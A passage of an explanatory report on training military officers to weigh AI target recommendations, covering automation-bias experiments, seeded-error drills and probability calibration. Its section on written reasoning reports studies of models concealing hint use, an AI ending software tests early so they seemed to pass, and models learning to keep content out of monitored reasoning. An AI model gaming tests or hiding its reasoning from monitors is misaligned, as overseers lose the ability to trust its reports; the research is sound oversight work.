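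Contradictions are helpful when they occur, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) describes earlier research in which people responded strongly to the consistency of a language model's answers and less to their correctness. The same review reports that statements of uncertainty can reduce reliance. This helps only if people become more cautious mainly about the wrong answers.

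Officers' opinions of a display are a poor substitute for testing it. According to *Is That Clear?*, interventions that make people think harder can reduce overreliance even though people like them less. An armed force that chose the display officers preferred might end up with the one that persuades them most easily.

### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

Many newer language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This looks more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards because the model produces it while working towards the answer. If the chain of thought were complete, it would answer much of Hill and Blair's objection that an AI's explanation may be a plausible story.

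A model's written reasoning is not always complete. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answers into questions for the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning disclosed this only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The military equivalent might be a target recommendation that depends on an unreliable informant's report, while the written reasoning mentions only the satellite image.

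Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations depend on a bad report, and the written reasoning reveals this in five of them. If an officer rejects those five, 15 of the remaining 95 still depend on a bad report, so the proportion has fallen from 20% to about 16%. The five disclosures are valuable, but reasoning that reveals no bad report is only slightly reassuring.

Written reasoning can be much more revealing in other settings. Naru News describes 2025 research by OpenAI in which an AI ended software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor given only the AI's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%. The usefulness of written reasoning therefore depends heavily on the kind of fault and on the model.

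Models have also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little ability to control what appeared in their reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI considered this reassuring because a model that cannot easily control its reasoning text is less able to hide something in it.

By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had less reassuring results. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

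One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40. Models can now do more of the work behind an answer without writing it down for people to check.

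AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when explicitly instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often they omit things in ordinary use. The test also concerned monitoring AI agents, not officers reading target recommendations. But an officer who reads a model's reasoning to find out what determined its answer, like someone monitoring an agent, relies on the reasoning to include that information.

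The OpenAI researchers expect chains of thought to become a weaker guide to models' reasoning as models become more capable. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that are better at predicting text tend to reason better without writing anything down. Later training that rewards good results can increase models' control over what they write.

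Training a model to give more acceptable reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The report describes a small training run that put pressure on the content of a model's reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. An armed force that retrained a model to give explanations its officers found more acceptable could likewise get better-looking reasons for equally bad recommendations.

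Officers can still use a written account as a list of claims to check. If the account cites a photograph taken at noon, an officer can open the photograph and look at the time and the vehicle. If it cites two intelligence reports, an officer can ask whether both came from the same informant. But an officer cannot check a sentence such as "the overall pattern is consistent with a launcher", however reasonable it sounds.

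## Practising with a system that fails: the process-control experiments

An officer who could check the date on a photograph may stop doing so once the system has been right for a while. Instructors can warn officers that the system makes mistakes. They can also use seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations deliberately included in training. The theory is that people learn to check a machine by experiencing its errors rather than by hearing about them. Psychologists in Berlin began testing this theory in the 2000s using a simulated spacecraft.

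### Meeting wrong diagnoses

In the first of these experiments, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 people to supervise a spacecraft life-support system that normally kept the cabin air within safe limits by itself. When a part failed, an automated aid named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could detect a wrong diagnosis by checking instrument readings, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so the researchers could record how many of the relevant readings they checked before ordering a repair.

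Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, warned all participants that a diagnostic aid could fail, but gave only some of them wrong diagnoses during training. They report that these participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning. When the aid then unexpectedly gave a wrong diagnosis, about one participant in five followed it. Those who did, roughly five people, tended to have checked little, but they were too few to show reliably whether the two groups differed in errors.

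A larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), gave better evidence. It used the same kind of task with 88 engineering students, all of whom heard that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so anyone who followed the aid soon discovered the error. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had experienced the early error followed this last, wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.5%).

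The benefit may not last long. When a wrong diagnosis came after five right ones, none of the 22 students who had met an early error followed it, compared with six of the other 22. When it came after 20 right ones, two of the students who had met an early error followed it, compared with three of the others. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit fades, but they give little reason to think it lasts through a long run of good advice.

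An early error did have a lasting effect on checking. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early error consulted 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap did not measurably shrink. The trust ratings of those who had seen the error fell sharply afterwards and recovered slowly, but never caught up with the other group's. Trust and checking can therefore change independently, which is another reason not to judge a course by asking officers how much they trust the system.

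Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Distrust did little harm in this task because a suspicious student could confirm a correct diagnosis with a few clicks. An officer who becomes equally suspicious but has no instruments to consult may reject good advice.

Checking more also does not guarantee that people take in what they see. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When questioned immediately afterwards, four of those five could not correctly report what the readings had shown. A course that only records whether officers opened the photograph would miss this mistake.

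### Learning about one fault does not protect against another

An aid can also fail by not reporting a fault. Bahner and colleagues tested whether practice with such failures would also make people more careful about wrong diagnoses. They used results from 23 engineering students. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for about half of the students. It worked perfectly for the rest, who were only told that it might fail. In the test, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed a third.

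| Failure in the test | Students who had met silent failures | Students who had only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| First fault the aid did not report | 18% missed it | 80% missed it |
| Second fault the aid did not report | 18% missed it | 22% missed it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

Practice with silent failures greatly reduced omission errors but had no visible effect on commission errors. Students who had learned that the alarm could fail looked at the instruments more often when the aid was silent, but checked its diagnoses no more than the others did.

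In the second row, the students who had only heard a warning did almost as well as the others once the aid had failed during the test. People do learn from the first real failure, but in an air-defence unit that failure could lead the crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

A later experiment trained 45 people in three groups and tested them a week later. One group trained with a reliable system, one with a system that gave wrong diagnoses, and one with a system that missed faults. People who had trained with the system that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, which supports the Berlin finding that people learn about the particular failure they experience. The groups' differences in trust had disappeared by the end of the test.

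This is a problem for courses meant to build a general habit of scepticism. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes a course in which students meet AI failures in increasingly serious tasks. It relies on inoculation theory, the idea that practice against weak or harmless examples of a bad influence helps people resist it elsewhere. Such a course could still work, although in the Berlin experiments the lesson did not transfer even between two functions of the same aid. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function people will rely on. Officers would therefore practise with aids that fail to give alerts as well as aids that give false ones.

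### When warnings help

People do sometimes learn from being told. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with a particular mix of cells. It made no errors on the first ten samples.

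Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. On the samples where the AI was wrong, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The group that read "20% wrong" did no worse than the others when the AI was right, so the warning did not simply make people reject recommendations indiscriminately.

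The evidence that the warning reduced errors is not strong. The "20% wrong" group differed clearly from the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. When the researchers accounted for which version of the instructions people had received, the overall difference among the groups was not statistically significant. But in a second experiment, a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors. In a third, people who read such a warning still made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked without the AI.

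The uninformed group also shows that encountering errors is not always enough to stop people from following wrong advice. Its members followed wrong advice more often in the second half of the assisted task than in the first, although they had already encountered several errors. Afterwards, they estimated the AI's error rate fairly accurately, at 22% compared with the true figure of about 17%. They seem either not to have known when the AI was wrong or not to have acted on that knowledge.

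*Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI in hiring, describes an earlier flight-simulator experiment in which people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to check the system did better than those who weren't. Crews of two in the experiment were as prone to the bias as people working alone, so adding a second officer may not help much.

None of these experiments directly compared telling participants the system's error rate with having them practise on seeded errors. Telling them the rate takes almost no effort, so a course can include both.

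### What a clean record proves

Training needs seeded errors because a good system makes too few mistakes in ordinary practice to teach much. Suppose that a system is wrong 5% of the time and that its errors are independent. The chance that 20 recommendations are all right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so an officer who works through 20 recommendations has about a 64% chance of encountering at least one error.

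The officer must also find out about the error. If officers learn whether a recommendation was right in only half the cases, their chance of discovering at least one error falls to 40%. If the system makes four equally common kinds of error, only about one officer in 500 will meet all four in 20 recommendations.

The same arithmetic shows how little a clean record proves. An officer needs to see at least 59 correct recommendations in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than 5% of the time. A system with a 5% error rate would produce a clean run of that length in 4.8% of attempts, but it would produce a run of 58 in 5.1%, which is just over the 5% limit.

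| Recommendations in a row without an error | Error rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above about 26% |
| 20 | Above about 14% |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |

In the mammogram experiment from *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists came to trust the system after ten correct suggestions, which were too few to rule out an error rate as high as 25%.

A system that is wrong only 2% of the time still has about a 70% chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 59 recommendations. A single error therefore doesn't prove that the true error rate is 5% or more, and a system that makes no errors in the test may still make them later.

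A run without errors is evidence that the system is reliable only in conditions similar to those in which the officer saw it work. If all 59 recommendations come from the same photograph, they may provide little more evidence than a single test.

### A worked staff exercise

The exercise below is based on these findings, but nobody has tested it in this form. It trains 20 brigade staff officers who will use a system that identifies targets and suggests where to move. In the training session, each officer receives 60 recommendations, 12 of which are wrong, and has a few minutes and a folder of evidence to decide whether to accept or reject each one.

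Twelve of the recommendations are wrong, three of each of four kinds. Another 12 are correct but look suspicious for the same reasons, because trainees might otherwise learn to reject anything odd. The remaining 36 are correct and don't look suspicious.

| Kind of error | A wrong recommendation | What exposes it | A suspicious one that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Strike a command post seen in a photograph | The photograph is nine hours old, and a patrol has since found the site empty | Cross a bridge shown in a two-day-old survey, which engineers confirmed this morning |
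| Unfamiliar setting | Treat a snow-covered shape as artillery, using a model tested in desert | A thermal image shows a tractor | The same model and snow, but a thermal image that shows a gun |
| Enemy deception | Strike a row of launchers | They give off no heat and have left no tracks | Strike launchers without tracks, because snow fell after they arrived, and a patrol has seen them move |
| Plausible invention | Move to a fuel depot cited in a supply report | No such report exists | Move to a depot with surprisingly large stocks, which the supply log confirms |

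Instructors have to know the right answers before they introduce the errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgements in science, recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified version and then changing one thing. If a folder contains two flaws, an instructor cannot tell which one an officer noticed. The evidence must also be good enough for officers to find the error in the time available, or the exercise will reward lucky guesses.

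The instructor should give feedback after every decision in the training session. The instructor first asks what the officer looked at and what it showed, because the Berlin students sometimes opened the right readings without noticing what they showed. The instructor then reveals the answer and points to the evidence that should have settled it. Feedback matters just as much when the machine's recommendation was right, since an officer who rejects a real launcher in the field may never learn of the mistake.

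A week later, the officers take a test with 60 new recommendations in the same proportions and receive no feedback until the end. The test needs separate scores for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Suppose the first column below shows the mistakes one officer would have made without training, and the other columns show the mistakes two trained officers make.

| | Untrained | Trained officer A | Trained officer B |
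|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 12) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 48) | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Correct decisions (of 60) | 48 | 51 | 33 |

B has mostly become more suspicious and now rejects half of the correct recommendations. An instructor who counted only wrong acceptances would miss this and rate A and B equally. To help B, the instructor could look at which correct recommendations B rejected. If they were mainly the ones that looked suspicious, B has learned to spot the warning signs but not how to investigate them.

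The exercise contains far more errors than a good system would make, because officers need to meet several of each kind. This high error rate distorts the overall score. Suppose the same officers later receive 320 recommendations from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and they accept and reject at the same rates as in the test. Of these recommendations, 16 are wrong and 304 are right.

| | Untrained | Trained officer A | Trained officer B |
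|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 16) | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 304) | 19 | 38 | 152 |
| Total mistakes | 31 | 42 | 156 |

Officer A did better than the untrained officer in the test but now makes more mistakes in total. Training has prevented eight wrong acceptances but caused 19 wrong rejections. The trade-off is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrong rejection. That may well be true of strikes near civilians, but perhaps not of warnings about incoming missiles. Instructors should therefore recalculate the scores for the error rate they expect in service, and tell officers that the exercise contains more errors than they will normally meet.

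One officer's score is also a rough measure. An officer who catches 75% of wrong recommendations on average could easily catch 7 of the 12 in one session and 11 in another. The class makes 240 decisions about wrong recommendations, which is enough to detect large changes in the average, though decisions by the same officer are not independent.

Instructors could test whether the seeded errors helped by giving a randomly chosen half of the class a training session in which all 60 recommendations are correct, along with a warning that states the system's error rate. Both halves would then take the same test. The officers who had trained without errors could do the session with errors afterwards, so nobody would miss the practice.

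A final session would hide three errors late in a series of 60 recommendations during an ordinary staff exercise. Officers who know they are looking for mistakes probably look harder than they would on a normal shift, and *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing results with and without an explicit instruction to look. The session would also test whether officers keep checking carefully after a long run of good advice, which the Berlin results leave uncertain. Each officer would see only three errors, so the results would be useful for the class as a whole but not for grading individuals.

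### What armed forces do now

Proposals for this kind of training are easier to find than tests of it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call such an exercise a "reliance drill" and, with healthcare as their main example, suggest that organisations use it to test whether staff can recognise mistakes in AI advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people who oversee AI train on cases where the AI's output is known to be wrong, and that overriding the system not harm their careers. An officer who learns to reject bad advice in an exercise may stop doing so if a commander complains about the delay.

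Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the US Army's Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that units should practise for AI that is wrong, unavailable or manipulated by an enemy, just as soldiers already practise navigating with a map and compass in case GPS fails. Hay would include such failures in wargames at military schools and in exercises at the Army's combat training centres, where units fight realistic mock battles. Experiments there could compare tired and rested units, or test whether soldiers respond differently to confidence scores and colour codes.

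Hay also cites NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated prompts. When the prompts were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less before deciding. An exercise for a whole staff should therefore record both whether officers discuss a doubtful recommendation and whether the commander accepts it. Hay argues for the training itself from psychology and military history, and wants the Army to generate its own evidence because civilian studies cannot reproduce the fatigue and danger of combat.

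Classroom teaching has begun to use similar material. In one instructor's guide, posted online, students look for planted errors in an award write-up, such as an unsourced "47% reduction in gear-deficiency findings." The instructor reveals each error only after the students have counted how many they found. The exercise gives practice in spotting plausible inventions, but not stale data or enemy deception.

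Augier and Porchia (2026), in *AI in Military Education*, add a reason to start early. They borrow the term "never-skilling" from medicine, where it describes people who never develop a skill because they hand difficult tasks to AI. A lieutenant who has always received finished target identifications may not know what a decoy looks like, and seeded errors would reveal this without teaching the lieutenant to recognise one. Such an officer would need to practise identifying vehicles without the system before practising how to catch its mistakes.

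The US Army's use of past shootdowns in Patriot training is the closest established military practice. No armed force appears to have published a trial of seeded errors that counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so the direct evidence for the method comes mainly from small groups of students who repaired a simulated spacecraft and could check reliable instruments at any time.

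## Teaching officers to judge probabilities: the study of 2,000 national security officials

Unlike the Berlin students, who could check a diagnosis by opening a few instruments, officers often have nothing similar to consult, so they must estimate how likely a recommendation is to be right and decide whether that is likely enough. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed about 63,000 probability estimates by 1,894 national security officials and found that the officials were far too confident. A few minutes of training helped, but none of the estimates concerned a machine's advice.

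### The officials and their estimates

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 19 classes at four military schools: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and Norway's school for defence intelligence. Officers normally have to complete a course of this kind to become colonels. Participants came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners; 73% were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes over 90% of students took part, so the results do not depend on a few volunteers.

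Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements, and participants estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 58% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 classes were overconfident, as were officials who answered in phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers.

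The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were asked to judge. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An officer who asks "is this vehicle hostile?" may therefore give a higher probability that it is hostile than one who asks "is this vehicle harmless?" and subtracts the answer from 100%.

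### How to measure calibration

Researchers measure calibration by grouping a person's judgements by stated probability and comparing that probability with the share of judgements in the group that proved true. The Brier score measures the person's accuracy in one number. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

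The officer in this example makes 20 judgements and is about as overconfident as Friedman's officials.

| Stated probability | Statements | Proved true | Squared gaps added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01 = 2.50 |

The total is 5.80, which gives a Brier score of 5.80 ÷ 20 = 0.29. This officer clearly knows something, because the statements rated 90% were true twice as often as those rated 10%, but the score is still worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Answering 60% and 30% instead of 90% and 10% would have given a score of 0.225.

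The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

- Uncertainty depends only on how many statements were true. Here 45% were, so it is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.
- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that proved true, or (0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 = 0.065.
- Resolution measures how well the person separates true statements from false ones. Each group's share differs from the overall 45% by 15 points, so it is 0.15² = 0.0225.

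Changing the answers to 60% and 30% removes all of the calibration error but leaves resolution unchanged. A course can therefore improve officers' Brier scores without making them better at telling true statements from false ones.

The officials in Friedman's study scored 0.280 on average, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. Almost all (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgement.

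### What two minutes of training changed

Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading an explanation, with a chart of results, that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of the 643 officials who did not read it. Their estimates were on average 23 points away from 50%, compared with 28 points for the other group, as if a typical "78%" had become "73%". Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this added caution. The improvement is good for two minutes of training, though the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

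The officials were available for only one survey, so Friedman tested the gain on the questions right after the explanation and not later. The study therefore doesn't show how long the gain lasted. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* gives some reason to think that such gains can last. In that experiment, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American football over 11 weeks, and less than half an hour of training modestly reduced their overconfidence. According to ScienceBlog, several military schools have since made Friedman's training part of their core courses.

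More caution helps only people who are already too confident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before a commercial course of three to four hours and again afterward, usually about a day later. In one task, the analysts gave a range for a city's population that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were much too narrow at first, and the course helped a lot. In the other task, they judged which of two cities was larger. They were already less confident than their 80% accuracy warranted, and the course made them more underconfident. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not teach analysts to notice when they were likely to be wrong.

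Judgments made in real intelligence work can also differ from survey answers. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had produced over about six years. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and where they erred, they showed too little confidence. Friedman suggests that an organisation's review procedures may reduce its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. If so, the survey is a better guide to the judgments of an officer who has 90 seconds than to those of a staff that has a week.

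The training's effect on decisions about machine advice is hard to predict. An officer who becomes less sure of a first impression may stop overruling a good system, but may also defer to a bad one. Friedman advises officials to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and to apply the same correction to advice from others. That correction would be a mistake with a machine whose 90% predictions are right 90% of the time. An officer who needs to be 75% sure before acting, and who lowers the machine's 90% to 60%, would reject advice that they should accept.

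Instructors could find out by adding one question to an exercise with seeded errors. Before accepting or rejecting each recommendation, officers would write down the chance that it was right. Sorting those answers would show whether an officer was too trusting or too suspicious overall, and the resolution part of the score would show whether the officer could tell good recommendations from bad ones. Sixty answers would be rather few for judging one officer, since researchers often need 100 or more.

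### When most alerts are false

Calibration training alone won't keep an officer from misreading a system's error rates. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If only 2% of vehicles are hostile, 10,000 vehicles include 200 hostile ones, of which it flags 190, and 9,800 others, of which it flags 490. Only 190 of its 680 alerts, or 28%, are right, though an officer could easily assume that about 95% are.

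Now suppose a second sensor with the same error rates examines every flagged vehicle, and its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 200 | 9,800 | |
| First sensor flags | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Both sensors flag | about 181 | about 25 | 88% |

This sum is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 49, or one hostile vehicle for every 49 others. Each alert multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 5 = 19, because the sensor is 19 times as likely to flag a hostile vehicle as a harmless one. One alert makes the odds 19 to 49, and two make them 361 to 49. If the second sensor does not flag the vehicle, that result exactly cancels the first alert, and the chance that the vehicle is hostile returns to 2%.

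However, an officer who insists on both alerts misses about 19 hostile vehicles instead of 10. The second sensor also helps much less if it tends to repeat the first sensor's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged half of the 490 harmless vehicles that the first sensor flagged, because both sensors misclassified the same kind of farm truck, only about 42% of the double alerts would be right.

The base rate can also change overnight. If 20% of the vehicles were hostile yesterday but only 2% are today because the enemy has withdrawn, the share of alerts that are right falls from 83% to 28%, although the classifier works as before.

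| Vehicles that are hostile | One alert is right | Two independent alerts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 42% |
| 2% | 28% | 88% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |

West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, but no description of past tests includes today's base rate. Officers will rarely know that rate exactly. If an officer can say only that between 1% and 5% of the vehicles are hostile, the chance that one alert is right lies between 16% and 50%. Even the top of that range is too low to justify firing on one alert when the officer needs to be 90% sure.

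The number of alerts can show that the share of hostile vehicles has changed. With these error rates, the classifier flags 23% of all vehicles when a fifth of them are hostile, but about 7% when a fiftieth are. A sudden fall in alerts is therefore a reason to trust each one less, as long as the classifier's error rates have stayed the same. They may not have if the weather or the enemy's camouflage has changed.

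### What "59 percent likely hostile" can mean

Some systems display a probability instead of a plain alert. Daniel Eichler, a military pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer, give a hypothetical example in their War on the Rocks article *59 Percent Likely Hostile*. A soldier's small drone finds three men a kilometre away. The software estimates a 59% chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance, and offers to investigate further, hand over tracking to a larger drone or coordinate a strike. Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to read the figure as a coin toss and others as a near certainty.

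Even a soldier who understands probability would need to know where the number came from. In the most useful case, developers have checked that about 59% of groups with this score proved hostile. In another case, the number is an internal model score between 0 and 1 that nobody has compared with outcomes.

A model might also predict what a human analyst would have said. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used a model that had learned from people's probability judgements about whether blood cells were cancerous. The model was right 94% of the time, but the probabilities it gave were much more cautious, because it had learned how confident people were as well as what they thought.

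An officer who has to apply rules of engagement also needs to know what "hostile" means. The label could mean that the men are armed, that they belong to an enemy unit or that they intend to attack. It could refer to the group as a whole or to at least one of the three men.

The figure also depends on a base rate, the share of groups that are hostile. Suppose 59% was accurate in trials where half the groups were hostile. The evidence about these three men then multiplied even odds by 59 ÷ 41, or about 1.4. If only 2% of groups on this trail are hostile, the same evidence raises the chance from 2% to about 3%. The soldier would still see "59 percent" unless someone had adjusted the system for local conditions.

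Eichler and Thompson propose basic classes in statistics and psychology for soldiers. They also want each unit to have an "application translator", an officer or sergeant trained in computer science who can explain the software and pass complaints to its developers. They test neither idea. A translator could at least find out which of these meanings applied, while a soldier on patrol could not.

### When a machine is confidently wrong

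A model's confidence can be accurate in trials and badly wrong elsewhere. The US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then with data from one that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an Air Force general said in 2021 that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time on the new data, but its confidence was 90%. If it gave 90% confidence for every answer, its Brier score was 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving 50% every time.

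This can happen because the model computes its confidence from the same learned patterns as its answer. A new viewing angle that makes a fuel tank resemble a missile can also make the confidence wrong. The general blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The account doesn't give the number of test images, so the figures are only rough. Still, the new angle caused the error and made the confidence figure misleading, so an officer looking only at that figure would have seen no sign of trouble.

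People can learn to correct for a machine's misplaced confidence if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people predict whether an AI was right based only on its stated confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the answer after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, they judged 55% of cases correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. Learning was harder when the AI was more likely to be wrong at higher confidence, and 44% of people in that group never learned to interpret its confidence.

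The overconfident AI in this experiment still gave higher confidence figures when it was right, a pattern users could learn. If a program reported 90% for nearly everything, its users could learn only to trust all its recommendations less. An officer would also need the results of past recommendations, which a unit may not get until long after a strike, if at all.

### Why a probability does not settle whether to fire

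Even a perfectly calibrated 59% probability that the three men are hostile does not settle whether to fire on them. Firing would do less harm on average only if killing a harmless group were less than about 1.4 times as bad as letting a hostile one go (59 ÷ 41), a ratio few officers would accept.

Striking and holding fire are also not the only options. Count the harm of missing a hostile group as 1 and the harm of a wrongful strike as 5:

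- Firing now causes an expected harm of 0.41 × 5 = 2.05.
- Holding fire causes 0.59 × 1 = 0.59.
- Checking with an independent sensor that has the 95% and 5% rates above, and firing only if it agrees, causes 0.41 × 0.05 × 5 + 0.59 × 0.05 × 1, or about 0.13.

The second look is worth taking unless the delay causes more than 0.46 units of harm, for example by letting the men reach the platoon first. The classifier provides none of these weights, and the calculation does not replace the law of armed conflict.

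In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that the best available odds may still be too low to justify the plan. A planning system that ranks three courses of action and marks one as best also leaves out how likely that one is to succeed.

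### Whether to show officers the numbers

One reason to state probabilities as numbers is that people misunderstand words. Before the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rated the plan's chances as "fair". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) recounts that General Gray, who worked on that assessment, still regretted 16 years later that he hadn't insisted on figures. Numbers also make it possible to score estimates against what actually happened.

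*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), a study partly from the US Army Research Laboratory, also provides experimental support. In the study, 445 people did tasks such as predicting whether a student would pass a course. Those who saw an AI's prediction with a measure of its uncertainty decided more accurately than those who saw only the prediction. But the researchers had used the correct answers to check the uncertainty figures before showing them to anyone, and they stress that a system in the field could not do this. The experiment therefore shows that good uncertainty figures can improve decisions, but not whether a system would give officers such figures in unfamiliar conditions.

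Numerical probabilities did not make officials reckless when Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested 407 of them on invented decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. The study addressed a common objection that numbers look more scientific than they are and so encourage rash action. In one group of 199, those who read percentages supported the rescue less than those who read words such as "likely" (4.5 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to wait for more information. In the other group of 208, support averaged over several scenarios hardly changed. However, extra caution is not always right, and the estimates came from human analysts rather than software.

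In the same study, people who estimated probabilities as percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases, especially if they were poor at the task. Someone who wants to leave room for doubt may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, while "very likely" covers anything above about 80%. Training that asks for percentages should therefore include feedback on how the estimates turned out.

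Showing people a machine's confidence does not reliably improve their decisions either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model but were not enough by themselves to improve the decisions they made with it. The scores help an officer choose between recommendations only if they are higher when the system is right than when it is wrong, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity.

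The best display for making a decision may also differ from the best one for learning. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices practised judging blood cells with the same AI, shown in one of three ways, and then took a test without it. Accuracy improved by about the same amount in all three groups, but only the novices who had seen the AI's original, overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Those who had seen probabilities that matched its 94% accuracy, mostly close to 0 or 100%, did not. Showing officers overcautious figures might therefore improve their calibration, but it would also teach them to misread the system if they later used it in the field.

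Much of the case against numbers applies only to numbers given without context. A screen could replace "59 percent likely hostile" with a report that 118 of 200 groups with this score proved hostile in trials in open desert last spring, when half of all groups were hostile. An officer in a mountain village could then see that the figure came from different terrain.

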